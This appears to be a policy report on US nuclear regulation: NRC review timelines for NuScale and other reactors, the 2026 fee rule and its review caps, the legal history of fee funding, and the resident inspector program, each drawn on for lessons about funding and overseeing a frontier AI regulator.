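| Months from application to final evaluation | 44 | 29 |
| Letters from the advisory committee | 28 | 1 |

The staff finished the review two months early, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. The NRC (2025) called the work "ahead of schedule and under budget" when it announced the approval.

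The main reason was that much of the work had already been done. The staff and the committee both did a "delta" review, which looked only at what had changed since the first design and what those changes affected. The committee held 70 percent fewer meetings. Between the two reviews, NuScale had also fixed several of the weaknesses that the first one exposed.

One such weakness involved boron, which operators dissolve in reactor water because it absorbs neutrons and helps stop the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind. In the first design, steam could condense and flow back into the core as nearly pure water, which might restart the reaction after the reactor had shut down. NuScale added holes that help the water mix, and baskets holding boron that dissolves into the water. NRC staff then ran their own simulations and agreed that the reactor would stay shut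 down. NuScale's calculated safety margin was small, and the committee asked the company to work out how much extra margin its cautious assumptions provided.

Staff were still arguing over another question in the final weeks. NuScale had classed a backup power system as not safety-related, so less strict rules applied to it. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), the transcript of a meeting that May, records two committee members asking why a draft seemed to contradict itself about the system's importance. Staff replied that the draft was out of date because they had since completed the agency's non-concurrence process, which lets employees formally object to a document. They kept NuScale's classification but concluded that the system still performed an important safety function and had to meet quality standards. An employee's objection could apparently still affect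 the text at that stage, even though the review was on course to finish early.

### Whether reviews have become faster

NRC reviews now take fewer months than they did in 2020, and the agency has lost about 500 employees since mid-2024. The review dates are only weak evidence that a smaller staff can do the same work faster.

The NRC measures review time from the date it accepts an application, which makes the improvement between NuScale's two reviews look larger than it is. The second application waited seven months for acceptance, and staff worked with the company during that time. The second review was 19 months shorter than the first by the NRC's count, but only 15 months shorter when measured from submission. Such uncounted work could become more common, because the NRC told GAO in 2024 that it would begin parts of the review of an incomplete application before formally accepting it.

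The NRC also did most of the work on NuScale's larger design before the agency began to shrink. The staff had nearly finished their evaluation by February 2025, a few weeks after the NRC reached its largest size in years. Only the committee's review and the final report remained.

The same is true of the best-known advanced reactor review. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead of water in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application that May and planned to finish its review in August 2026. It finished in December 2025, after about eighteen months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC issues final safety evaluation for TerraPower's Kemmerer Unit 1* (2025). But the staff had completed a draft safety evaluation by February 2025, as the American Nuclear Society's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction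 permit* reported. The commissioners later approved the reactor, the first commercial one not cooled by ordinary water to be approved in more than 40 years.

A construction permit also requires less than a design certification. TerraPower had to show that its preliminary design was sound enough to start building. It must submit a final design before it can run the reactor, and the NRC will do much of the detailed checking then. The 18 months for Kemmerer and the 41 months for NuScale's first design are therefore not directly comparable.

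The NRC carried out one large review entirely while it was shrinking. In July 2025 it accepted an application from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to build a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. It completed the safety review in June 2026, five months ahead of schedule and with fewer resources than planned. This is the best evidence for the agency's present way of working, though here too the staff had a head start. They had reviewed the site several years earlier for a separate permit, a type of review that takes 29,000 hours on average, and had studied some of the reactor designer's methods in separate reports.

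Hours would be better evidence than months, but the NRC's published totals of hours date from March 2025, before any of these three reviews ended. "Under budget" and "fewer resources than planned" are relative to the NRC's own forecast, which may have been generous. The NRC billed $213.4 million in fiscal 2025 for work it charges to individual companies, and $126 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, a drop of about a fifth at an annual rate. The drop suggests fewer hours, but a government shutdown disrupted billing in autumn 2025, and the NRC had begun charging developers of advanced reactors less per hour.

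Some of the improvement came from changes the NRC made before the cuts. *Response to the NuScale Design Certification Application Lessons Learned Report* (Shams and Smith, 2022) describes small core teams that cover several subjects, estimates of hours tied to risk, and audits in place of many formal questions. Staff reviewing Kairos Power's test reactor settled more than 400 questions through audits and simple requests for confirmation. These changes reduce paperwork without obviously reducing scrutiny, and they work best with experienced reviewers.

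The records show that the NuScale review was narrower but staff still pressed the company on the hardest problems, and that the Clinch River review was quick. It won't be clear whether staff missed anything at Clinch River until the final design is reviewed or the reactor has run for its first few years. Reused work, better-prepared applications and better management most likely explain the faster pace up to 2025.

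### What would differ for a frontier model

The NRC struggled to keep up with NuScale even though nuclear designs change slowly. When the company announced in 2020 that the staff had approved its 50-megawatt module, it was already describing a 60-megawatt version. AI developers release new models every few months, so a single developer might release several in the 22 months that the NRC took to review NuScale's second design. The first would be out of date before the review ended. Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would give testers up to thirty days.

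Reactor design also has more accepted methods than AI evaluation. NuScale's engineers could use established codes for pressure vessels and decades of experiments on how water boils. When they needed a new method, they sent it to the NRC in a separate report, and once the NRC had approved it, they could use it in later applications. AI evaluators have many tests of what a model can do, but no agreed way to show that it will not do something dangerous in a situation nobody tried. An AI regulator could also approve methods separately. If it first settled how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, its staff would not have to debate the method again with every release, though they would still have to update the test as models improved.

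The hardest practice for an AI regulator to copy is the delta review, which focuses on what has changed since an earlier design. NuScale could list the parts it had changed, and engineers could work out what each change affected. The NRC has spent even less time on smaller changes, with an average of 263 hours on an amendment to a new reactor's license, compared with 179,395 on a design certification. But when a developer trains a new AI model, nearly all of its internal parameters change, and nobody can yet tell from the parameters which earlier safety findings still hold. Even a modest amount of extra training can change behavior that the developer did not mean to alter.

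AI evaluators have one advantage over the NRC, which had to judge NuScale's reactor from calculations and tests of its parts because nobody had built one. An AI regulator can run the finished model thousands of times before the public gets it. It could also separately review the parts of a safety case that change little between models, such as the developer's security, its monitoring of users and its procedures for withdrawing a model. Those parts would suit a delta review, so the regulator could keep most of its limited time before each release for testing the model.

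## How the 2026 fee rule charges the industry for its regulator

Companies such as NuScale pay the NRC by the hour to review their designs, but these hourly bills cover less than a fifth of the agency's budget. Most of the rest comes from a yearly charge on companies that already hold licenses. The NRC sets both charges in a rule it rewrites every year. Under the current rule (NRC, 2026), published on June 16, 2026, fees cover about 84 percent of the budget and taxpayers cover the rest.

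### From the budget to the bills

The law requires the NRC to recover "approximately 100 percent" of its budget after subtracting a list of excluded activities. Taxes pay for those activities, so industry does not fully fund the agency, although people often say it does because of the 100 percent figure.

| 2026 fee rule | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget | 971.5 |
| Minus excluded activities | 152.6 |
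| Left to recover through fees | 818.9 |
| Minus expected service fees | 188.2 |
| Left to recover through annual fees | 630.7 |
| Annual fees after a small correction for late payments | 630.6 |

Half of the excluded money, $76.4 million, goes to what the NRC calls fee relief. This includes support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves, an exemption for nonprofit universities, and discounts for small businesses. Another $38.6 million helps developers of advanced reactors, partly by paying for the NRC to prepare rules for their designs. Most of the rest is for international work and homeland security.

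The NRC must first charge service fees for any work it does for one identifiable company, such as a license review or an inspection. Annual fees then cover the remaining costs, including work that benefits many companies, such as writing rules, training staff and doing research. In 2026 they also pay for part of an office move.

Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend. It appropriates the full amount, and the fees then reduce the cost to the Treasury as they come in. The NRC expects fees to repay $756.2 million of the $892.3 million it has requested for 2027. If it billed more, taxpayers would pay less, but the agency would have no more to spend. It also needs Congress's permission to keep the fees, because another law would otherwise require it to send them to the Treasury.

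Companies learn late in the fiscal year what they owe. Congress passed the 2026 budget in January, and the NRC proposed its fees in March and made them final in June. It had to collect the annual fees by September 30.

### Why an hour costs more when staff leave

The NRC charges $337 for an hour of professional work, up from $318 in 2025. It calculates the rate by dividing its costs by the hours its staff can spend on direct work, such as reviews and inspections:

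Hourly rate = (pay of direct staff + program support + agency support) ÷ (number of direct staff × direct hours per person)

The hourly rate for 2026 is about $337, which is $788.9 million divided by the total hours for 1,582.1 posts at 1,481 hours each. Program support includes supervisors and other staff who help the reviewers and inspectors. Agency support includes offices, computers, personnel services and the Inspector General. The NRC usually bills contractors' work separately.

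Dividing each cost by the total hours gives the parts of the rate, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| What an hour pays for | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of direct staff | $148 | $154 |
| Program support | $47 | $49 |
| Agency support | $122 | $133 |
| Full hourly rate | $318 | $337 |

The costs in the formula fell by about 3 percent, but the hours fell by almost 9 percent. The 2026 budget has 121 fewer direct posts, mainly because of the deferred resignation program and other departures. The NRC also expects each person to do 26 fewer hours of direct work, mostly because staff are spending more time on leave and in training.

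Agency support costs fell only from $313.8 million to $312.3 million. They were spread over fewer hours, which accounts for $11 of the $19 increase. One company asked why these costs had stayed almost flat while the agency shrank. The NRC replied that it still had to maintain its buildings, computer systems and financial services.

Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, which covers only the pay and benefits of direct staff in the reactor safety program.

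### One plant's bill and one applicant's bill

To set the annual fee for a power reactor, the NRC starts with the $682.4 million it budgets for operating power reactors. It subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to collect from them in service fees, then adds small amounts for transport and low-level waste. The total, $527.6 million, is divided equally among 95 reactors, which comes to $5,554,000 each.

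Each reactor's owner also pays $325,000 toward regulating spent fuel and closed reactors, and pays for inspections by the hour. The table adds one person-year of inspection as an illustration.

| Charge for one reactor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual fee for an operating reactor | $5,554,000 |
| Annual fee for spent fuel and decommissioning | $325,000 |
| 1,481 hours of inspection at $337 | $499,000 |
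| Total | $6,378,000 |

The two annual fees total $5,879,000, regardless of the reactor's size or whether anything goes wrong. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran 90 percent of the time would pay about 75 cents per megawatt-hour produced. If it sold its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour, the annual fees would equal almost 2 percent of its revenue. The owner would pay extra for any license changes it requested.

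An applicant's bill is simpler because it does not yet include an annual fee. A review that takes 10,000 hours costs $3.37 million at the full rate and $1.54 million at the reduced rate, plus the cost of any contractors. One commenter worried that existing plants would have to make up the difference. The NRC replied that Congress had made the support costs left out of the reduced rate an excluded activity, so taxpayers pay them. These costs come to $19.4 million in 2026.

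An average design certification would cost $60.5 million at the full 2026 rate, or $27.6 million for an advanced reactor, if the NRC could still charge for every hour.

### The caps on service fees

For applications accepted on or after October 1, 2026, the new rule caps the service fee for each type of review that ends in a final safety evaluation, so the NRC can no longer charge for every hour. Executive Order 14300 called for these caps, and the NRC (2026) said they would help companies plan their budgets. After accepting an application, the NRC must also look for a lower cap that suits that case. Applications accepted before October 1 get individual caps too.

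The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning something the company did or failed to do that was within its control, was not caused by the NRC, and led to a long delay or much more work. A government shutdown does not count. If the NRC goes over a cap for any other reason, it must finish the review without charging the extra cost to the applicant or other companies, so taxpayers pay it.

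The rule gives caps at both hourly rates but does not list the hours used to calculate them. The two caps for a given review appear to be based on the same hours and contractor costs, so the hours can be worked out by dividing the difference between the caps by the $183 difference in hourly rates.

| Type of review | Cap at the full rate | Cap for advanced reactors | Hours implied |
|---|---|---|---|
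| Design certification, no earlier approval | $33.6 million | $17.0 million | 90,700 |
| Standard design approval, no earlier approval | $32.7 million | $16.6 million | 88,000 |
| Operating license | $21.7 million | $10.7 million | 60,000 |
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | 45,500 |
| Early site permit | $8.1 million | $4.8 million | 18,000 |

The cap for a design certification therefore covers about half the hours that the six completed certifications took on average, and fewer than the quickest one took. The cap for an early site permit, which approves a location before a company chooses a reactor, covers about 60 percent of the average.

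The NRC says it based the caps on past reviews, left out unusual cases such as those where the applicant was not diligent, and allowed for savings it has made or expects to make. It may be right, since its recent reviews have been faster. But if a new design took as many hours as the average past design, the NRC could not bill for about $30 million of its work.

Some commenters warned that staff would avoid work that might push a review over its cap. The NRC disagreed and said caps would encourage reviewers to find the most important safety problems early. Both effects are plausible, because a manager close to the cap has a reason to drop minor questions, which would have helped in the NuScale review, but also to drop a hard question that might matter. The steam generator problem took years to settle and could easily have used up a tight budget.

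The caps also exclude early talks and the check that an application is complete, so the NRC can still bill every hour it works before accepting an application. Companies asked it to count hours toward the caps from the day they apply, but it refused because it cannot estimate the work until it has a complete application. It says it will track the efficiency of those earlier steps in other ways.

The NRC plans to set binding deadlines in a separate rule. Once a deadline passed, the agency would have to stop charging the applicant even if the bill was still below the cap, unless the applicant had caused the delay.

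### How Congress came to charge the industry

The NRC's oldest power to charge companies comes from the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which called for government services to particular people to be "self-sustaining to the full extent possible". The act let agencies set fair charges based on their own costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest. It did not specify whether an agency could charge a whole industry for the cost of regulating it.

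That question came before the Supreme Court in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission had calculated that regulating cable television cost it about $1.1 million, and had charged cable companies 30 cents per subscriber each year to recover it. The Court distinguished fees from taxes. A person pays a fee for something they request, such as a permit, that gives them a benefit other people don't share, while Congress can tax people who get nothing in return.

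The Court read the 1952 act as allowing only fees, since it doubted that Congress had meant to give agencies the power to tax. The agency could charge cable companies for the benefits they received, but some of the money spent on supervising them must have benefited the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". The Court told the agency to reconsider its charge. In a companion case, *FPC v. New England Power Co* (1974), the Court rejected yearly charges that the Federal Power Commission had imposed on whole industries.

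The NRC could still charge for its work on one company's application. The First Circuit (1982), a federal appeals court, reasoned that such charges covered work that a utility had requested and needed to get a permit. But the NRC did not charge for research or writing rules, because those benefited more than one company.

Congress changed this in 1986, when it told the NRC to collect up to 33 percent of its budget from license holders. The NRC set an annual fee of $950,000 for each reactor. Thirty-one reactor license holders challenged the fee before the D.C. Circuit (1988), arguing that Congress had handed its power to tax to the NRC. The court upheld the fee. According to the Justice Department's memorandum to the Supreme Court, *Florida Power & Light Company, et al. v. United States of America* (1988), the judges assumed that the fee was a tax but held that Congress could delegate it by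 giving the NRC adequate standards. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented because the NRC had not tried to work out which companies benefited and by how much.

The Supreme Court ruled on similar charges, levied on pipeline companies, in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). A magistrate had found that those charges were really taxes, and *Constitutional Problems with Fee Schedules* (1988), an article in the Energy Law Journal, had argued that the main purpose of such fee schedules was to raise revenue. The Court held that Congress can let an agency set either fees or taxes if the law gives the agency clear enough principles to follow.

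Congress kept raising the share of the NRC's budget that the nuclear industry had to pay. In 1987 it told the NRC to recover at least 45 percent. To do so, the NRC proposed in 1988 to remove its caps on fees for reviews and inspections. The 2026 caps bring back that kind of limit.

In 1990 Congress required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, and it later eased the target to about 90 percent. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 set the present target of roughly 100 percent after exclusions. It also limited the annual fee for an operating reactor to the 2015 level plus inflation, as far as practicable. For 2026 that limit is $6,537,000, and the actual fee is almost $1 million below it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 added the reduced rate for advanced reactors and further exclusions, which took effect in October 2025.

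Over these seventy years, Congress first made the industry pay almost all of the regulator's costs, then began moving some of them back to taxpayers, mostly to help companies that want to build new reactors.

### Objections to fee funding

Hourly billing would reward slow work at most companies, and critics say it does so at the NRC, but the agency cannot keep extra income. If reviewers spend more hours on an application, the applicant pays more, license holders pay less in annual fees, and the agency's budget stays the same. The billing system's weakness is that it does not penalize the NRC for being slow, since applicants cannot go to another regulator. The caps at least give applicants the cost estimate that NuScale lacked in its first review, with consequences if the NRC exceeds it.

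The NRC's annual fees cover whatever its service fees do not, so faster reviews raise annual fees, even for reactor owners who want no review. The NRC expected to collect $15.5 million less in service fees from the operating-reactor group in 2026 than in 2025, partly because of quicker license renewals, the end of the NuScale review and a government shutdown. That drop accounted for more than half of the increase in reactors' annual fees.

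Each company also pays more of the fixed costs when fewer companies share them. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating group for 2026, which saved each of the other 94 reactors about $59,000. If 15 reactors closed and the group's costs stayed the same, the annual fee would rise from $5.55 million to about $6.6 million and exceed the legal limit.

This has already happened to some smaller users of radioactive materials. Connecticut took over regulating its own users in 2025, which reduced the number under the NRC from about 2,300 to about 2,200. The NRC needed slightly more money from the group, so fees rose for those who remained. A typical industrial radiography company, which uses radiation to look for cracks in metal, now pays $34,300 a year instead of $31,700.

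High fees might deter new companies from applying. NuScale's bill for its early talks was large for a startup, but a small part of what it spent preparing its application. Congress has also made entry cheaper. Advanced reactor developers pay the reduced rate, including for early talks until September 2030. New small reactors start paying annual fees only after successful startup tests. The NRC thinks the caps may attract more applicants.

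A more serious worry is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay its staff. The NRC's system makes this harder because the law requires companies to pay, a published formula sets the amount, and a company cannot withhold money over an inspection it dislikes. The agency also does not earn more by approving more applications, although a larger industry would eventually make the agency easier to fund.

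Companies that pay for a regulator have an obvious reason to want it smaller. Several commenters on the 2026 rule complained about the size of the NRC's budget, and some asked for savings in the general work that annual fees pay for. Several wanted the agency to lower their fees with money left over from earlier years, which the NRC said it needed direction from Congress to do. These requests are reasonable, but rule writing and research have no single customer to defend them when the industry asks for savings.

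Companies also complained, fairly, that they were paying higher fees while the agency lost staff. The annual fee for a reactor rose by 4.4 percent. The NRC based the 2026 fees on every post in its budget, though it expected to leave hundreds of them empty. It can spend some of the money for empty posts on contractors or carry it over to later years.

Fee funding did not protect the NRC's workforce from the hiring freeze or the resignation offer, because it determines where the agency's money comes from, not whether the agency may hire. The NRC's experience suggests that fees mainly save taxpayers money, although supporters of fees for an AI regulator sometimes treat them as a source of independence.

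### What the same charges would cost AI developers

Frontier AI developers could afford a regulator as large as the NRC. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. The table compares that revenue with one developer's share of three possible budgets, each split equally among five developers. The smallest budget would pay for 200 posts at the NRC's average cost of about $347,000 each.

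| Regulator's yearly budget | Share for each of five developers | Percentage of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $971.5 million, the whole NRC budget | $194.3 million | 0.29% |
| $818.8 million, the part that fees cover | $163.8 million | 0.24% |
| $69.3 million, for 200 posts | $13.9 million | 0.02% |

At that pace, Anthropic takes in $194 million in about 25 hours, so the sum is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue. The annual fees for the reactor in the earlier example took almost 2 percent of its revenue, more than six times as large a share. Revenue overstates what developers have to spare, because they spend enormous sums on computing, but a charge of 0.3 percent would be unlikely to change what any of the largest ones could build.

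Hourly charges would matter even less to them. A 10,000-hour evaluation at the NRC's full rate would cost $3.37 million. The hourly rate might be higher for AI, because evaluators would earn more and a small agency would spread its overheads over fewer hours. The regulator could bill separately for computing, as the NRC does for contractors, so that each developer paid for the computing its own model required.

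An equal split works reasonably well for reactors because most large ones need similar oversight, but it would be a mistake for AI developers, which differ much more. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose 39 percent of it to a $194 million fee, and might stop developing frontier models for that reason alone. Larger competitors might then support the fee because it kept others out.

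The NRC has a better method for nuclear fuel plants. It scores each type of plant on how much regulatory effort its safety and security require, and divides the cost according to those scores. A plant that handles highly enriched uranium pays $5.8 million a year, while one that makes ordinary reactor fuel pays about $2 million. An AI regulator could score developers on how many frontier models they release, how dangerous the models' abilities are and how widely people use the models. It could also limit the fee for small companies, as the NRC does.

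Charging a percentage of revenue would be simpler, and no company could call it unaffordable. But the fee would match the cost of regulating each company less closely, and developers with many other businesses would argue about which revenue counted. Setting fees by effort scores, with a cap based on revenue, would probably work best.

Congress would have to authorize any such charge. Under the 1952 act, an AI agency could probably bill a developer for an evaluation it had requested. The agency could not charge the whole industry for research, rule writing or general monitoring, because the Supreme Court rejected such charges in 1974. Under the pipeline decision, Congress could allow them by specifying who must pay and which costs the agency may recover. Congress should also let the agency keep the fees, which would otherwise go to the Treasury.

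### Very few payers, and no licenses yet

Having only five payers would be a bigger problem than the size of the fee. If one of the 95 reactors closed, the others would each pay about 1 percent more. If one of five AI developers left the market or merged with a competitor, the remaining four would each pay 25 percent more, or $243 million instead of $194 million. A developer that refused to pay while it fought the charge in court would withhold a fifth of the fee income.

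The NRC already has one fee group with a single private payer, because it regulates only one privately owned uranium recovery site. That site's annual fee rose 82 percent in 2026, from $27,700 to $50,300. The amounts are small, but they show how unstable a fee becomes when nobody else shares it. The NRC uses tax money for part of its uranium work, partly to keep these fees steady. It also uses taxes to pay for some of its work on research reactors and medical isotope plants, since only two of the 29 such facilities in operation owe annual fees.

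An AI regulator could do the same on a larger scale. Taxes could pay for a permanent core staff, and fees could pay for evaluations and part of the general work. A reserve worth a year of fees would give the agency time to adjust if a developer left or refused to pay. Congress could also charge more companies, such as those that adapt frontier models for risky uses, though the agency would then spend more time deciding who owed what.

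With only a few companies paying fees, each would also have more influence. A nuclear operator with one reactor pays less than 1 percent of the NRC's budget. An AI developer that paid 20 percent could tell Congress that the agency was wasting money, and members would listen. Developers could also complain together. Publishing the fee formulas and each company's bill would help, because outsiders could then see whether a company's fee had fallen after it complained.

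A regulator has no license holders to charge until it issues its first license. The NRC fills part of this gap by billing companies for early talks and for reviewing their applications, long before they can sell electricity. An AI regulator could likewise charge for evaluations before it had the power to approve or reject models. But these evaluations would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide might not request them.

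Before it received any applications, a new AI agency would need money to hire people, write rules and develop tests that evaluators could trust. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with advanced reactors and chose to have taxpayers fund the preparation. The $19.2 million for that work in 2026 falls under excluded activities, so existing plants do not have to pay for rules that will mainly benefit their future competitors.

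AI developers already have large revenues, so they could start paying sooner than a reactor startup. Congress could require companies to register once they trained a model above a certain size, and charge them an annual fee from that point, whether or not a license existed. Congress would still have to appropriate money for the first year or two, while the agency worked out who had to register and how much each should pay.

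## The resident inspector program

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. No other country requires as much, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, an article from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association. The inspectors work at the plant every day, and their time is part of the inspection time on the plant's bill. Some proposals for supervising AI companies would copy resident inspectors first.

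### Why inspectors moved to the plants

Federal inspectors originally worked from regional offices and traveled to the plants. From June 1974 to October 1976, the NRC and its predecessor tried placing some of them near reactors. The staff judged the idea workable mainly because inspectors made better use of their time, according to Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997).

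In April 1977 the staff compared five options. The NRC could leave inspectors in the regional offices, move them close to the plants, or station them full-time inside the plants. It could also keep an inspector on duty around the clock, either at each plant or in each control room. The staff recommended full-time inspectors inside the plants, without round-the-clock cover. A week has 168 hours, so covering a single post day and night would have taken at least four people.

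The commissioners agreed in June 1977 to put inspectors at every operating reactor and at some under construction. The first 20 started in fiscal 1978, and the NRC planned to have at least one at each site by fiscal 1981. The program was already expanding when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole plant, and that an inspector who saw the same managers every day might stop being objective. The NRC addressed both concerns in a March 1980 report. It treated residents as generalists and sent specialists from the regional offices to support them. To keep residents objective, it set rules on how long they could stay at a plant and how they should behave, and it has been revising those rules ever since.

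### A resident's work

According to the NRC, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators at work. They walk through the plant to check the condition of its equipment, and they observe tests and repairs of important systems. They also talk to employees, who can bring them safety concerns in confidence or mention that something looks wrong.

Much of a resident inspector's job is reading the plant's own problem reports. Every plant records its faults and mistakes and what it did about them. Inspectors check whether the company has noticed its problems, judged correctly how serious they are and fixed them. A company that does this well will catch many faults that no inspector would see.

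Residents can check only a small part of a plant's activity. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs their work, tells them to choose "smart" samples instead of random ones. They concentrate on the equipment that ranks highest in estimates of how likely each failure is to lead to an accident. If the company takes good care of that equipment, the NRC infers that the company's general methods are sound. The manual warns that these rankings can understate the importance of passive parts, which have no moving components and do their job just by staying intact.

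When something goes wrong, the residents are usually the first NRC staff to investigate. Other inspectors join them if the event is serious or calls for special knowledge. Residents also keep working when Congress fails to fund the government on time.

The regional specialists examine in more depth subjects such as engineering design, radiation protection, security and fire protection. A resident has to know enough about each subject to recognize a possible problem and call the right person. Inspectors can ask engineers at headquarters for help with hard technical questions, though the division directors on both sides must approve more than 16 hours of help.

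At least one resident or a qualified substitute should be at the plant every weekday, and a gap should last no more than three working days. The NRC also requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends and on holidays, at times the company cannot predict. That minimum covers less than 1 percent of the more than 5,600 such hours in a year.

### Access and training

Federal regulations give inspectors a right to be in the plant, and 10 CFR 50.70 requires the owner to provide them with a rent-free office, including heat, light and cleaning. The office must be private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the people in it (GPO 2014). The suggested size is 250 square feet (FindLaw). The NRC supplies its own furniture and communication equipment.

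The same rule gives residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Like employees, they must show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation controls. They do not have to negotiate each visit or wait for the company to prepare a tour, which is a large part of why a resident is more useful than a visiting inspector.

Some residents worked in the Navy's nuclear program or at nuclear companies, while others come straight from college. They train with experienced inspectors and at the NRC's center in Chattanooga. Candidates then face a board of at least three people, who test whether they can apply what they have learned to situations they are likely to meet at a plant. Every three years, residents take a refresher course on their plant's type of reactor. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* describes a special pay scale for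 residents and bonuses for moving to a plant and staying in the job.

### What happens to a finding

The NRC sorts inspectors' findings through the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting operating reactors and rating their safety performance. The agency introduced it in April 2000 because people considered the previous ratings inconsistent, highly subjective and hard for outsiders to understand.

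The process divides safety into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern accidents: preventing the events that start them, making sure the systems that stop them are ready, maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and preparing for emergencies. Two concern the radiation exposure of workers and the public, and the last is security. The NRC judges each plant by its inspection findings and by performance indicators, figures the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

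Suppose a resident inspector finds that a maintenance crew fitted the wrong part to an emergency pump. If the NRC judges the problem minor, the inspector tells the company, which must correct it, but the NRC does not publish or track it. Otherwise, the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the risk of an accident and gives it a color, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (the most serious).

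The NRC reports a green finding in a public inspection report, and the company fixes the problem. After a white or worse finding, the NRC generally inspects further to find out why the problem occurred and whether the company has dealt with the cause. It combines these findings with the performance indicators, and gives more attention to a plant with several bad results than to a plant with one.

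Few findings are rated white. Over a recent ten-year period, inspectors made 972 findings while checking how plants identify and fix their own problems, more than under any other inspection procedure. Only 12 of them were white (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*).

### How many inspectors each plant gets

The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. It had 170 to 175 in the mid-1990s, when more plants were running. The 95 power reactors operating today are at about 55 sites. The NRC assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three.

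Sites with two or more reactors used to have an additional resident inspector. In 1988 the NRC began assigning each site one more resident than it had reactors, a policy it called N+1. The agency was worried about safety at the time, and the extra inspector could look into a particular plant's problems. It also became easier to cover vacations and training, or to help at other sites.

The NRC began exempting well-run sites from the policy a few years later, but it withdrew exemptions seven times between 1993 and 1999 when performance declined. In September 1999, *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999) proposed the present numbers. The change affected 34 sites with more than one reactor. Travers, who then headed the NRC's staff, argued that plants had become much safer. The average reactor had shut down automatically 5.28 times in 1985, compared with an estimated 0.49 in 1998.

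The N+1 policy also put inspectors in the wrong places. Budget cuts had fallen mostly on the regional offices because the policy protected posts at the plants. The regions then had to borrow residents from well-run plants to inspect troubled ones. Travers wanted to move the extra posts to the regions, which could send inspectors where they were needed.

He kept the second resident at the 33 sites with a single reactor. With only one resident, the region would have to send a substitute for every vacation or training course, and the resident would have no colleague who knew the plant well enough to discuss a problem. A second resident also provides modest protection against regulatory capture, because a company would have to win over two people.

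The policy also affected who paid. In 1999 the NRC billed a plant for all of its resident inspectors' time except leave, but only for the hours that regional inspectors spent on direct inspection. Moving a post to a region therefore shifted some of its cost to the annual fees that all reactors share. If the NRC still billed this way, two residents would cost a plant about $1 million a year at the 2026 rate.

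The NRC has had difficulty keeping its resident inspector posts filled for decades. In fiscal 1997, 39 people left the resident program, or 22 percent of its staff, twice the rate of three years earlier. Seventeen of them left the agency, and only one of those retired. When the NRC advertised the vacancies internally, almost nobody applied, so it often hired from outside. It sent some of the new hires to plants within six months, before they had finished qualifying.

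The problem seems smaller now, though the NRC has not solved it. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. An office with two posts would fall below that level if one stayed empty for more than about ten weeks. During the 2025 hiring freeze, senior resident posts at seven sites were among the few jobs the NRC could still advertise.

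Since 2025 the NRC has required its staff to send the commissioners a yearly report on resident vacancies, qualified applicants and the cost of temporary cover (NRC, *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2025). The agency also offers departing residents an anonymous survey, where the reasons for leaving they can select include that management puts the industry ahead of safety.

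### Keeping residents independent

Residents usually live near the plant, so they may meet its employees at school events or in the supermarket. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must tell their NRC managers about any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. They may recommend a contractor to the company only in an emergency and with their NRC managers' approval. Regional supervisors visit and call, partly so that the company's managers are not the only people a resident talks to about the plant.

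The strictest safeguard is a limit on how long a resident may stay at one plant. The NRC has changed it repeatedly.

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping residents |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Loss of experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
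| 1998 | 7 years | Savings on moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

The NRC has usually relaxed the limit because of staffing or money. Nobody had shown whether residents could stay objective for longer. Callan, who headed the staff in 1997, wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped residents remain objective, but he offered no measurements.

GAO warned in 1983 that forcing resident inspectors to move would drive out experienced ones. It also found that a resident typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. A resident who took two years would therefore have had one year of fully effective work under the original three-year limit, compared with eight under the present limit. GAO suggested that managers move individual residents when they saw a reason to, and the NRC followed that advice for four years before returning to a fixed limit.

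The NRC estimated in 1983 that relocating also cost each resident an average of about $7,700, partly because mortgage rates had risen. By November 1997, residents below senior rank had been at their plants for an average of only 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1. Most were well short of the five-year limit, so the NRC was losing more experience to promotions, transfers and resignations than to the limit. The prospect of another forced move may still have encouraged some residents to leave.

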